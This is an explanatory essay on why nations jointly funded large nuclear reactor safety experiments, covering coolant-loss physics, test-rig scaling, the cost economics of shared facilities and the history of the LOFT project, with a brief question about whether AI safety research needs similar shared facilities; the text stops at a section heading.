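# Expensive test facilities as the reason for shared reactor safety research, and whether AI safety research has a comparable need

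## Why reactor safety depended on large experiments

Reactor safety research is the study of how nuclear reactors behave in accidents and how to keep those accidents from releasing radioactive material. Much of it consists of experiments, some on purpose-built reactors and others on large rigs of pipes, pumps and heaters. Since 1958, countries have jointly funded many of these experiments, and the usual explanation is that the facilities are too expensive for one country. Whether that explanation is right, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) safety research has a comparable need, depends partly on what the experiments were for and why they had to be so large.

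### How a reactor is cooled, and how it can lose its coolant

About two-thirds of nuclear plants in the United States use pressurized water reactors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safety Issues with Pressurized Water Reactors* (2008). Splitting uranium atoms heats the core. Water under high pressure carries the heat to a steam generator, where the heat boils water in a separate circuit, and that steam drives the turbine. According to the *Reactor Concepts Manual* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, cooled water enters the reactor vessel through a pipe called the cold leg and falls through a ring-shaped gap along the vessel wall, called the downcomer. It then turns at the bottom, rises through the fuel and leaves through the hot leg. Each main pump moves roughly 100,000 gallons a minute. A boiling water reactor, the other common type,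 has no steam generator. Its water boils in the vessel, and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms, called fission products, are radioactive and warm the fuel as they decay. A reactor needs cooling long after shutdown to remove this decay heat, so losing the water is dangerous even after the control rods have stopped the chain reaction.

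A loss-of-coolant accident is one in which a break or an open valve drains the water that cools the core. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the American rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), defines it more narrowly. It covers pipe breaks that lose water faster than the normal supply can replace it, up to a complete severing of the largest pipe in the system. In that worst case, the pressure collapses, much of the remaining water flashes to steam, and a mixture of water and steam rushes out of the break, a phase engineers call blowdown. Emergency pumps and tanks then have to refill the bottom of the vessel and reflood the core before the fuel overheats.

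The fuel sits inside metal tubes, called cladding, made largely of zirconium. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. The rule therefore caps the calculated cladding temperature at 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and limits how much of the metal may oxidise and how much hydrogen may form. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and decay heat must be removed for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

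### Why regulators rely on safety codes

The important word in that rule is "calculated". Nobody is going to sever the main pipe of a working power station to see whether the emergency cooling copes, so the licensing decision rests on a safety code, a computer program that predicts how the reactor would behave. Under the eCFR rule the applicant must compare the predictions with applicable experimental data and estimate the uncertainty that remains. The alternative is to build the model from a set of required and acceptable features, many of them deliberately pessimistic, known as Appendix K. Small errors have legal consequences: if a mistake in the model shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, the plant's operator has 30 days to report it. (On 1 July 2026, as Power Magazine reported, the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules that reaches into Part 50,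 where this one sits.)

A computer code can be checked only against real events, and large pipe breaks have been too rare to supply the data, so researchers used experiments instead. Analysts predict the outcome of a test, the operators run it, and the difference between the two shows where the code is wrong. In *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012), the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an OECD agency that coordinates nuclear research among its member countries, counted fifty international comparisons of this kind between 1974 and 2012. The comparisons also showed that a code's results depend partly on who runs it, which specialists call the user effect.

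Reactor manufacturers also did experiments, but regulators had a reason to want their own. According to an NRC account of its research from the 1970s, that research was meant to independently confirm the safety margins found in licensing, while the work of the manufacturers and the utilities' research institute was aimed more at supporting plant design.

The need for large experiments was clear by the early 1970s. In Idaho, government engineers had built Semiscale, an electrically heated model of a reactor's cooling system, to test the computer codes then in use. Tests in 1970 and 1971 showed that in certain cases steam pressure in the pipes would keep any emergency water from reaching the core, according to the Idaho National Laboratory's *Semiscale Blowdown Tests*. The findings reduced the safety margins that engineers had assumed. Long public hearings on emergency cooling followed in 1972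 and 1973, and the question led to what the Nuclear Energy Agency calls the largest nuclear safety research programmes in history.

### Why small experiments did not suffice

Tests on the Semiscale rig had uncovered a problem that calculation had missed, but because the rig was small, nobody could be sure that a full-sized reactor would behave the same way.

It is difficult to reproduce in a small model how steam and water share a space. Suppose engineers build a model with the proportions of a German rig called PKL, which has the full height of a reactor but 1/145 of the volume. They keep the height because gravity drives the natural circulation of water when the pumps are off, and the driving pressure depends on the height of the hot and cold columns as well as the difference in their density. The cross-section must therefore shrink by a factor of 145, which makes the passages about twelve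 times narrower if they all shrink alike. Power and flow shrink by the same factor, so the water moves at its original speed through these narrower passages.

Whether steam and water then separate depends on a contest between the speed of the flow, which mixes them, and gravity, which pulls the water to the bottom. In its simplest form engineers write this as the Froude number:

Fr = v / √(gD)

Here v is the speed of the flow, g the acceleration due to gravity and D the diameter of the pipe. Making the pipe twelve times narrower at constant speed raises the number by a factor of about three and a half. Water that would settle along the floor of a real hot leg, with steam running above it, may travel through the model as froth or slugs. The narrow pipe also has twelve times as much wall for each litre of water, so heat from the metal boils off more of the water. Designers can enlarge a particular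 pipe to correct one of these distortions, but this usually creates another elsewhere.

The separation of steam and water matters because a break that passes water empties the reactor much faster than one that passes steam. It became more pressing after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which shifted attention from a severed main pipe to small leaks. The flow in a small leak is slower, so gravity has time to separate the water from the steam, leaving more room for error in the codes' predictions. The OECD LOFT Project (1990), reviewing its tests in a small American reactor, reported that this separation had been poorly modelled in large pipes.

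The clearest measurement of the scale problem came from a full-size rig. In July 1990 Eric Beckjord, the NRC's director of research, summarised tests at the Upper Plenum Test Facility in *Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*. The facility was a full-scale model of a 1,300-megawatt reactor's vessel and pipework, with a simulated core. The tests addressed a question close to the one Semiscale had raised. Emergency water enters through the cold legs and has to fall down the downcomer while steam rushes up it towards the break, and the steam sweeps some of the water out before it reaches the core. For the conditions of one test, a formula based on one-fifth-scale experiments predicted that no water would get through, and a second formula predicted about a tenth of the amount measured.

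The reason was the width of the downcomer. In the full-sized downcomer, most of the water that entered near the break was lost, while most of the water from the two pipes farthest from the break got down. Beckjord noted that in a rig with 1/21 of the volume, there was no discernible difference between the loops, and refilling did not begin until the vessel had lost all its pressure. Size did not fully explain the difference, since results from LOFT, at about 1/50 of full volume, tended to agree with those from the full-scale rig. The full-scale rig also differed from a real reactor, whose downcomer wall would give off three to five times as much heat.

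The full-scale tests showed that more emergency water would get through than American rules assumed. The rules had required analysts to treat all the water injected during the bypass period as lost, but in the later part of that period about 90 per cent would have got through. Regulators could therefore have kept licensing reactors using small rigs and pessimistic assumptions, as they did for some years. In this case, the large experiments showed how pessimistic the assumptions were. That knowledge has commercial as well as safety value, because a plant with a proven margin may be able to run at higher power. It also improved the computer codes. One version of the NRC's program had predicted that 24 per cent of the water would get through in a test where 47 per cent did, and its successor predicted about 47 per cent.

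Building a larger rig does not make up for its lack of real fuel. An electric heater can be programmed to imitate decay heat, but it contains no fission products, so it cannot show how much radioactive iodine or caesium escapes when cladding bursts, or where that material settles on its way out. Researchers still need real fuel to study this, preferably fuel that has spent years in a reactor. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis*, from March 2026, traces the main accident tests on long-used fuel to a line of furnace experiments whose heating rate, 5 °C a second, came from early studies of brittle cladding. That rate does not represent an actual loss-of-coolant accident, and the data may not apply to every accident that regulators have to consider.

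### The kinds of facility

A test reactor is built to expose fuel, materials or whole systems to chosen conditions, not to produce power for sale. The one at Halden in Norway is the longest-lived example in the shared programmes. Test reactors often have loops, which are separate coolant circuits inside or beside the reactor. A loop reproduces the pressure, temperature and water chemistry of a power station around a few fuel rods, while the rest of the reactor runs under its own conditions.

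An irradiated fuel rod is too radioactive to handle directly, so technicians use remote manipulators to cut, measure and photograph it in a shielded room called a hot cell. An experiment on real fuel generally needs both a reactor and a hot cell, and a country may have only one of them.

An integral test facility is a scaled model of a whole reactor cooling system, heated electrically or by nuclear fuel. It shows how the parts act on one another, which a test of a single component cannot. The NEA describes four that have served its shared projects:

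| Facility | Country | Plant modelled | Volume scale | Heat source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOFT | United States | 1,000 MW pressurized water reactor | about 1:50 | Nuclear core, half normal length |
| LSTF | Japan | 1,100 MW pressurized water reactor | 1:48 | Electric, full height |
| PKL | Germany | 1,300 MW pressurized water reactor | 1:145 | Electric, full height |
| PSB | Russia | VVER-1000, a Russian pressurized water reactor | 1:300 | Electric, full height |

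LOFT was the only one with a nuclear core. Simpler installations include a 60-cubic-metre steel vessel in Germany for studying steam, gases and iodine inside a containment building, and a set of connected rooms in France. National programmes originally built these facilities to answer their own safety questions, and usually shared them later.

### The NEA and its joint projects

The NEA dates from February 1958. Its Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI) reviews the state of research facilities and supports joint projects, which are research programmes whose members share the cost and the results under one agreement. The first joint project began at Halden in June 1958. According to the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*, members have since completed close to 60. This total includes each follow-up phase as a separate project, as well as some databases of operating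 experience, which need no test facility. The early projects also covered more than safety. The NEA calls LOFT, which became a joint project in 1983, the first devoted fully to safety research.

Three terms from economics help explain why anyone would share a test facility. A fixed cost stays the same whether a facility runs one experiment or many, as a bakery owes the same rent whether it sells ten loaves or a thousand. The marginal cost is the cost of one more experiment or user, like the flour and heat for one more loaf. A club good is something that many can use at once but that can be withheld from those who do not pay, like a members' swimming pool on a quiet day. Test results are temporarily a club good, because one more country can read the data at almost no extra cost, and the NEA generally withholds results from outsiders for about three years after a project ends.

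Compute is the processing capacity used to train, run or study AI models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run, inspect and alter the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some AI safety research needs a great deal of compute, and some needs access to models that only a few firms have. Does AI safety research also need something that no one wants to pay for alone?

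## What a test facility costs and when sharing pays

Whether a facility is too expensive for one country is usually better judged by comparing its cost with the value of the results to that country than with the country's budget. A government with a nuclear industry can find a few million dollars a year for something it badly wants. Whether the results are worth the cost depends largely on the fixed costs, which the country would bear whether it ran one experiment or many.

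### What the money pays for

Construction is usually the largest single expense. An electrically heated rig needs a pressure vessel, pipework, pumps, heaters and instruments. A test reactor also needs a nuclear core, shielding, a containment building and a licence. The construction cost does not depend on how many experiments follow, and it is a sunk cost, meaning the owner cannot recover it by closing the facility early.

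The next cost is yearly operation. A test reactor needs licensed operators, guards for its fuel, inspections and constant maintenance, even in weeks with no experiments. A reactor that runs for fewer days burns less fuel, but one on a fixed schedule burns about as much with one test rod in the core as with ten. A heated rig has no nuclear fuel to buy or guard, so it is generally cheaper to run. It still needs people who know how it behaves, and a laboratory cannot dismiss them between tests and expect them to come back. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries* (2007), a review of which facilities were worth saving, therefore treats staff and their knowledge as part of what a rescue has to preserve.

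The cost of a single experiment covers what the next one will not reuse: the test rod, its sensors, the fittings that hold it in the loop, and the calculations that predict the result. Irradiated rods then go to a hot cell for weeks of examination. The hot cell, with its own licence and staff, is a fixed cost, but each rod's examination is an additional one.

The last cost is dismantling. Taking down a heated rig is mostly ordinary demolition, but a reactor leaves spent fuel and radioactive steel that someone must remove and store. This costs about the same after ten experiments as after a thousand. Closing the reactor only makes the cost due sooner, which gives the owner of an old reactor some reason to delay closing it.

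### The cost of one experiment

Let F be the fixed cost for a year, v the marginal cost of one experiment and n the number of experiments in that year. Then:

yearly cost = F + v × n

Dividing by n gives the average cost of an experiment:

cost per experiment = F/n + v

Since construction happens only once, an accountant has to spread it over the facility's life before it can go into F. If the owner borrows a sum B and repays it in equal instalments over T years at an interest rate r, each year's instalment is:

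B × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

The budget below is invented. It is for a test reactor that costs $100 million to build and runs for 25 years, with interest at 4 per cent.

| Item (invented figures) | $ million a year | Does closing the reactor avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, repaid over 25 years | 6.4 | No |
| Staff, fuel, security and maintenance | 8.0 | Yes |
| Money set aside for dismantling | 0.6 | No |
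| Total fixed cost, F | 15.0 | Only the 8.0 |

Suppose that a facility has a fixed cost of $15 million a year and that each experiment adds $0.5 million, including $0.2 million for examination in the hot cell. The average cost per experiment is then $15.5 million with one experiment a year, $3 million with six, and $1.75 million with twelve. An owner with unused reactor time can run a partner's experiment for an extra $0.5 million, and anything the partner pays above that helps cover the fixed cost.

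When m members share the bill equally and all of them receive every result, the calculation has one more step:

yearly cost per member = (F + v × n) / m

Running six experiments a year in the hypothetical reactor costs $18 million. A country that owns the reactor alone pays $3 million per result, while each of ten members sharing it equally pays $0.3 million. A single owner with enough questions to study can spread the fixed cost F over more experiments, but it needs partners to split the total cost.

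### When sharing pays

Let V be the yearly value of the results to one country, meaning the most it would pay rather than go without them. Let K be the cost of coordination, which includes negotiations and meetings as well as any tests that members accept as a compromise and none of them would have chosen. Sharing decides whether the experiments happen at all when two things are true:

V < F for every member

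V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₘ > F + K

These lines leave out the cost of the experiments, v × n, which is often small compared with F. Where it is large, it belongs on the right-hand side of both lines. The first line means that a country that values the results at more than F will build the facility alone. Partners may still save it money, but the experiments would happen without them.

Suppose ten countries want the results from the hypothetical reactor. One values them at $6 million a year, three at $4 million each and six at $1 million each, for a total of $24 million. Six experiments a year cost $18 million and coordination adds $2 million, so the countries together gain $4 million a year by sharing the reactor. The results are not worth nearly enough to any one country for it to cover the fixed cost on its own.

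The project would fail if the countries split the cost equally. Each would owe $2 million, twice what the results are worth to each of the six smallest, so those six would stay out. The other four together value the results at $18 million, which is enough to pay for the experiments but not for coordination. If the countries instead pay in proportion to how much they value the results, the largest pays $5 million, the middle three about $3.3 million each and the smallest six about $0.8 million each, and all ten pay less than the results are worth to them. But a country can then lower its bill by understating how much it values the results, which is a central problem in theories of burden-sharing.

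Once the reactor exists, the construction money has been spent and the owner must pay for dismantling whatever happens. The members then need only $8 million for operation, $3 million for six experiments and $2 million for coordination, or $13 million in all. Three countries, the largest and two of the middle group, together value the results at $14 million and could cover this. Justifying the reactor before construction would have taken at least seven countries. It is therefore much easier to find partners for an existing reactor than for a proposed one. The owner may also have answered most of its own questions and no longer want to pay the running cost alone, as happened with LOFT.

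### Buchanan's theory of clubs

The economist James Buchanan set out the standard theory of such arrangements in "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965). Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, traces the theory to a disagreement with fellow economist Paul Samuelson about goods that many people use together. Samuelson thought that people would understate their interest in such goods and leave others to pay, so governments had to step in. Buchanan agreed about large groups, but argued that each member of a small group can see that its own conduct affects what the others do, which makes cooperation more likely. The NEA, which had 28 member countries in 2007, is closer to a small group than a large one.

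Even a small club needs a way to exclude people who do not pay. Buchanan expected people to hesitate to join if others could enjoy the benefits for free, and he described his theory as one of "optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion".

Buchanan's example was a swimming pool. As Essential Scholars (2023) explains, more members bring down the cost for each, but the optimal number of members and the optimal size of the pool depend on each other. Buchanan's theory solves for both together. Each newcomer saves the existing members less than the one before. If a project costs C and its members share the cost equally, a newcomer who joins m members saves each of them C / (m × (m + 1)). In the invented project, where C is $20 million, the fifth member saves the other four $1 million each, while the eleventh saves the other ten about $0.18 million each. The pool also gets more crowded as it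 gains members, and at some point the added crowding outweighs the saving.

A test reactor's loops hold a limited number of rods, so one country's experiment can delay another's. Members can all use the same data, however, so a group formed mainly to share data can be much larger than one formed to share reactor time. A new member may even make the results more valuable to the others. *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries*, a 2001 summary report from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, cited quicker and deeper international consensus on safety as one reason for running facilities jointly, and a consensus presumably carries more weight when more regulators share it.

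Buchanan also changed his mind about how a club should charge. In the 1950s he wanted drivers to pay for highways through a fuel tax, which rose with use, and a fixed licence fee. The equivalent for a reactor would be to charge v for each experiment and divide F among the members. By the mid-1960s, according to Marciano, he had dropped the charge for use because he had concluded that nobody could measure the delay each driver caused to the rest. He preferred to divide the common cost among members, in shares that could differ. Buchanan's *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?* gives golf and swimming clubs as examples of places that can rely on dues because charging for each use may cost too much to administer. Unlike a highway authority, a reactor operator knows roughly what each experiment costs, so it can use either method.

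Another of Buchanan's arguments makes the usual explanation of shared reactor research hard to verify. He held that no outside observer can know what people would pay for something until they face the choice. When several countries share the cost of a facility, an observer can infer that each valued the results at least as much as its own share, but not that the largest member would have refused to pay the full cost.

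### How the CSNI used cost as a filter

For its 2007 review, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency considered a facility only if it cost more than $1 million a year to run or more than $2 million to replace. The experts who advised the CSNI needed a rule they could apply without knowing what each country would pay, and they thought facilities above either threshold were the ones that countries would need to finance together.

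The review then classed running costs as low if they were under $1 million a year, medium from $1 million to $2 million, and high above that. It classed replacement costs as low if they were under $2 million, medium from $2 million to $10 million, and high above $10 million.

| Facility | What it was | Running cost | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, Norway | 19 MW test reactor with hot cells | High | High |
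| ATR, United States | 250 MW test reactor | High | High |
| LSTF, Japan | Integral test facility, full height and pressure | High | High |
| PKL, Germany | Integral test facility, full height | Medium | High |
| PANDA, Switzerland | Large connected vessels for steam and gas | Medium | High |
| PACTEL, Finland | Model of a smaller Russian-designed reactor | Medium | Medium |
| APEX, United States | Quarter-height model at reduced pressure | Low | High |
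| PUMA, United States | Quarter-scale boiling water reactor model | Low | Medium |

The fifteen entries in the list of fuel facilities are all test reactors or hot cells, and all fall in the highest class for both running cost and replacement cost. Costs vary more among the thirteen facilities for studying coolant flow. Only LSTF cost over $2 million a year to run, and six cost less than $1 million. Those six passed the filter because they would be expensive to replace, so high running costs cannot explain why they needed international attention.

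The classes are coarse. The top one has no upper limit, so it includes both Halden and a reactor with thirteen times Halden's power. RD-14M, a Canadian rig, is listed with a medium running cost in one table and a high running cost in another.

The thresholds are also surprisingly low. Japan and Germany could each afford a rig that cost $1 million or $2 million a year. The experts worried that governments, which had been cutting safety research, would not be willing to pay, and that a large facility, once lost, would probably not be replaced. At least for the heated rigs, "too expensive for one country" is therefore better read as "more than any one government was still willing to pay". This weaker reading fits the formula, which compares F with V and does not include national wealth. The stronger reading, that one country could not afford the facility, is more plausible for test reactors,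 which were the most expensive facilities to replace. The review thought one of them, the French reactor PHEBUS, too expensive for the CSNI to organise a joint programme there.

Cost decided only which facilities the experts examined. To compare their usefulness, they scored each one on every open safety question it could help to answer and added up the results:

score = sum of (safety relevance × gap in knowledge × importance of the facility)

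Each factor takes the value 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3. PANDA, for instance, scores 1.0 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 on passive safety systems, which are designed to cool a reactor without relying on powered pumps. These values mean that the question is highly important, the knowledge gap is moderate, and the facility can contribute directly. PANDA scores only 0.18 on the layering of hot and cold water in pipes and tanks, because the experts rated the safety relevance of that question as low. Its total over five questions is 1.9, compared with 2.9 each for LSTF and PKL. Only facilities with a high score and a medium or high replacement cost became candidates for CSNI action.

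This score is a rough stand-in for V, but it doesn't account for how many countries want the answer. RD-14M had the highest score among the coolant-flow rigs, 3.1, but it has few potential members because few countries operate the Canadian type of heavy-water reactor it models.

The experts' predecessors had recommended maintaining coolant-flow facilities for each major reactor type in North America, Europe and Asia. By 2007 the group considered this impractical because budgets were tight, and proposed keeping at least one for each type worldwide. Keeping one facility instead of three saves the fixed costs of the other two, but it makes every country dependent on the remaining facility's host.

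The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021) used a higher figure. It treated a replacement cost above EUR 5 million as an important consideration, along with running cost and whether the facility was unique. General inflation since 2007 would explain only part of the increase. The 2021 review also called for special scrutiny of test reactors because they cost so much to run and replace.

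### Five conditions for cost-driven sharing

Countries can share a test facility for reasons that have little to do with money, such as expertise or a common view of safety. Cost is the reason only if five conditions hold.

1. The cost is large and indivisible. A country cannot always economise by building a smaller model, as the full-scale tests of emergency cooling showed. If a country can rent a little of what it needs, it can do without partners, however large the owner's bill. The 2007 review made no recommendations on human error or plant control for a similar reason: researchers could study them with cheap facilities, or with none.

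2. Many countries can use the results at the same time. A test on a common type of fuel serves every regulator whose plants burn it. A test on a rare reactor design leaves fewer countries to divide the bill.

3. The members can keep the results from those who do not pay, at least for a while. The NEA's delay before publication does this. Without some such delay, a country that expects the project to go ahead anyway has little reason to contribute.

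4. Sharing the results does little commercial harm. In 2001 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency listed commercial sensitivities and intellectual property among the continuing problems of cooperation. Twenty years later the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency still left out most hot cells and test loops that companies owned and used mainly to support reactor vendors or operators. In the formula, whatever a member expects to lose by informing its rivals comes off its V. If the losses are large enough, the total falls below F + K even though the results are valuable.

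5. A host is willing to open the facility. The CSNI does not intend to act as host itself, and both reviews make its help conditional on a substantial contribution from the host country. The experts who reported in 2001 had recommended saving three rigs, PANDA, PKL and SPES. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, PANDA and PKL went into a joint programme, and SPES did not, because it had no support from its host country.

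## The LOFT reactor: a national facility that became a shared one

By 1982 the United States had been planning, building and running its Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, LOFT, for twenty years. It no longer wanted to pay for the reactor alone and was willing to open it to other countries. LOFT is the best documented of the shared facilities, and its history shows at what stage the owner began to need partners.

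### From a single meltdown to repeated tests

Early in 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, planned one destructive test in which engineers would run a small pressurized water reactor at full power, remove its coolant and let the core melt. According to the OECD LOFT Project, they hoped to show that the containment building would hold the radioactive material and that the meltdown could be controlled.

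The project also had a commercial motive. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, explains in *Cost, Schedule, And Design Aspects Of Selected Atomic Energy Commission Construction Projects* (1971) that little was known about the consequences of such an accident. The project's supporters believed that the resulting caution about where and how to build reactors was costing the industry money.

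Congress authorised LOFT in July 1963 at an estimated construction cost of $17.6 million, and the AEC expected to finish it by March 1966. The builders then found a bed of lava rock directly under the site of the containment vessel and took about 18 months to solve the design problems it caused. The reactor's purpose also changed. Power stations were growing larger and there was pressure to put them nearer to cities, so the AEC came to rely less on distance and containment and more on emergency cooling. In May 1967 the head of its reactor division made emergency cooling a priority for LOFT and dropped the test that would have destroyed the core.

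That meant an almost complete redesign, because the reactor now had to lose its coolant many times and survive. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Endowment of Uranium* describes a more complex water system and a special tank to receive the escaping coolant. Some parts came second-hand from the *Savannah*, a nuclear-powered merchant ship on its way to the scrapyard.

The AEC was also imposing stricter engineering standards on all its reactor projects. LOFT was only about ten per cent complete when the AEC applied them, according to Idaho National Laboratory, although the eighty-ton pressure vessel already existed. The main contractor could not produce design documents that the AEC would accept. Most construction on the site stopped from May 1968 to October 1970, and the AEC replaced the contractor in June 1969.

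By June 1970 the construction estimate had doubled to $35.0 million. Building work had risen from $11.2 million to $24.4 million, and engineering and inspection from $2.5 million to $7.9 million. The AEC was also spending operating funds during construction. It had first expected to spend about $19 million of these funds, but by May 1971 it expected to spend $48 million by the middle of 1972. The construction estimate and the revised operating estimate add up to $83 million, and the reactor had not yet run a test.

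Even this was too low. In 1975, with the first non-nuclear tests still months away, GAO put the total cost of LOFT so far at more than $155 million. That figure covers the whole project, not just the building. GAO asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, how the rising cost had affected the rest of safety research. The committee (1975) answered that the spending had led "directly or indirectly to deficiencies" in several other areas. In 1969 it had asked for a cheaper and faster programme, and had said it knew of no regulatory decision on large reactors that the main LOFT tests would settle. By 1975 it was more favourable, and expected the tests to provide useful checks on the methods for calculating accidents, though not data that would apply directly to a large reactor.

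By then the cost was attracting attention in Congress. GAO's *This Country's Most Expensive Light Water Reactor Safety Test Facility* (1976) collected five consultants' answers to questions from a Senate committee, including why LOFT would no longer be a meltdown experiment.

### The American tests

LOFT came into service in 1976 with a core that produced 50 megawatts of heat. It had two coolant loops. One worked normally, with pumps and a steam generator, and the other had quick-opening valves that simulated a broken pipe. When the valves opened, the coolant rushed into a tank. The operators could then refill the system and prepare another test.

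The NRC ran 36 experiments at LOFT between 1976 and 1982. Three of them, from 1978 to 1981, simulated a severed main pipe with the nuclear core supplying the heat. The cladding stayed much cooler than licensing calculations had predicted, partly because water rewetted the fuel early in the accident. This result was hard to apply to a power station because specialists suspected that early rewetting would matter much less in a full-sized core than in LOFT's half-height one.

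After Three Mile Island, the NRC ran 25 more tests, on small leaks and on combinations of equipment failure and operator error. One of them reproduced an incident at a power station in Arkansas. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* claims that the tests persuaded doubters that results from Idaho could be scaled up to commercial plants. The laboratory was assessing its own tests, however, and the argument about early rewetting had not been settled when the foreign partners arrived.

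### Why the United States wanted to stop

By 1980 the NRC had done most of the work it had planned, and LOFT cost $50 million a year to run. That cost depended little on the number of tests, so the NRC could save a large amount only by closing the reactor.

In July 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) called LOFT the "largest single expenditure in the safety research budget". It recommended properly funding the tests planned through fiscal year 1982 and then decommissioning the reactor "unless it is taken over by the nuclear industry". The committee had American companies in mind, not foreign governments, and thought the industry might use the reactor to improve how it operated its plants.

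The NRC set up a second panel, with seven members from government agencies and eight consultants, to consider whether to follow this advice. The panel reviewed three schedules, which would end testing in 1982, 1983 or 1985. The longest included several experiments that would severely damage the core. NRC's *Report of the LOFT special review group* (1981) recommended support through fiscal year 1983. The NRC essentially accepted the advisory committee's position but allowed limited testing into 1983.

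The committee expected LOFT to have largely completed its work for the NRC by the end of 1982, and it had complained for years that the reactor displaced other research. None of this advice rested on the United States being unable to afford LOFT. In terms of the cost formula, another year of results had become worth less to the NRC than the money saved by closing the reactor.

### The search for partners

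Other countries already knew what they would be paying for, because the NRC had made its results widely available and several governments had sent staff to work with the team in Idaho. The team first held separate talks with individual countries. It found general support and broad agreement on what to test, but concluded that bilateral talks could not produce a working project. The large fixed cost was probably part of the difficulty. No single contribution would keep the reactor open, so each country needed to know what the others would pay before its own offer was of much use.

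The Department of Energy had inherited LOFT from the AEC, while the NRC paid for the tests. Early in 1982 the department formally asked the NEA to find out whether an international project was possible. In June, experts from NEA member countries met in Paris to discuss an American list of nine to fourteen experiments. Most were extensions of earlier tests, but two or three would overheat the fuel until it released fission products, at temperatures between about 1,030 and 1,530 °C. These would cost significantly more, but most participants saw them as an important reason to continue. The experts settled on a three-year programme costing about $80 million.

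Participants at a second meeting, in Munich in July, cut the list to about eight and dropped the idea of rupturing steam generator tubes, which LOFT probably could not do effectively. The NEA's steering committee approved the project in October, and the reactor passed to the new programme in November, less than a year after the department's request.

The first members were Austria, Finland, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Spain became the tenth in September 1984. The United States took part through the Department of Energy, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American electricity companies. Through EPRI, the industry helped keep LOFT open, though it did not take over the reactor as the advisory committee had suggested.

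A management board approved the programme and each year's budget, and a group of technical specialists advised it. The Department of Energy became the operating agent, responsible for running the facility and carrying out the experiments, and employed the engineering company EG&G to do the work. Each member could send up to three experts to Idaho.

The agreed budget was $91.21 million (given as $91.25 million elsewhere in the same account), or about $11.4 million per experiment. The account's summary does not break the total down by member, so it is unclear how much of the cost the United States passed on to the others. The total was well below what the earlier rate of $50 million a year would imply, since running LOFT at that rate from November 1982 to the last test in July 1985 would have cost more than $130 million. Either the new project ran the reactor for less than the NRC had, or the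 United States paid some of the cost outside the shared budget.

### Eight experiments

| Date | Accident simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 1983 | Steam generators lose their water supply | Pumping in cold water and venting through a relief valve cooled the core safely |
| 23 June 1983 | Three-inch break in the hot leg, pumps stopped early | Core stayed covered |
| 14 July 1983 | Same break, pumps stopped late | Almost the same minimum amount of water in the core |
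| 3 October 1983 | Cold leg severed, American licensing conditions | Significant margin against fuel damage |
| 3 February 1984 | Cold leg severed, British licensing conditions | Significant margin against fuel damage |
| 5 March 1984 | 1.8-inch break in the cold leg, high-pressure emergency pumps fail | Core uncovered; newer codes predicted the accident well in general |
| 19 December 1984 | Large break in the cold leg, emergency cooling delayed | Some fuel rods burst and released fission products |
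| 3 July 1985 | Valve failure, followed by severe overheating | Central fuel bundle partly melted |

Before the two paired tests in the summer of 1983, analysts had expected the timing of the pump shutdown to strongly affect whether the core stayed covered with water. The timing made hardly any difference because steam and water had separated in the hot leg near the break, and the developers changed the codes as a result.

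The members wanted different experiments. The NRC brought its test of October 1983 from its own programme and chose conditions as close as possible to those in the American licensing rules. The British wanted a similar accident with the minimum emergency cooling that their proposed reactor at Sizewell would have. They also had the pumps disconnected from their flywheels to reduce the early rewetting that they thought LOFT exaggerated. Italy proposed the small break of March 1984, and West Germany took the lead on the first fission product test. Two versions of the same pipe break, each designed around a different country's approach to licensing, made up a quarter of the shared programme.

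### The budget runs short

The programme soon looked likely to cost more than $100 million. The technical advisers reduced the forecast to $93.5 million by cutting back the examination of irradiated fuel, some new instruments and some of the computer analysis. This was still about $2 million over the agreed budget, and several countries were struggling to fund even their existing contributions, a problem that lasted until October 1984.

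The board adopted a compromise called Option 5 in February 1984. (The account dates the discovery of the shortfall to the end of 1984, presumably a slip for 1983.) The experiments would go ahead and the budget would stay at $91.25 million, but the members would do much of the definitive analysis themselves, with help from EG&G. Britain, Italy and West Germany each led the analysis of the test it had shaped. Switzerland and EPRI agreed to compare the members' calculations for two other tests.

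Such work is an in-kind contribution, meaning staff, fuel, analysis or facility time given in place of money. Option 5 moved the cost of the analysis from the shared budget to laboratories in the member countries, so the project's total no longer included it. The members later felt that they had gained from working more closely together, but they had accepted the plan because there was no money for anything else.

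The plan also made them more dependent on the United States. Their payments towards the reactor gave them the test data, but to analyse it properly they needed the NRC's latest safety codes, which they had to negotiate for separately. The NRC had found that developing codes was slower and more expensive than it had expected, and it now wanted to release new versions only to countries that agreed to send back specific analyses. The board accepted this, and by July 1984 all the members had satisfactory arrangements.

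### The fission product tests

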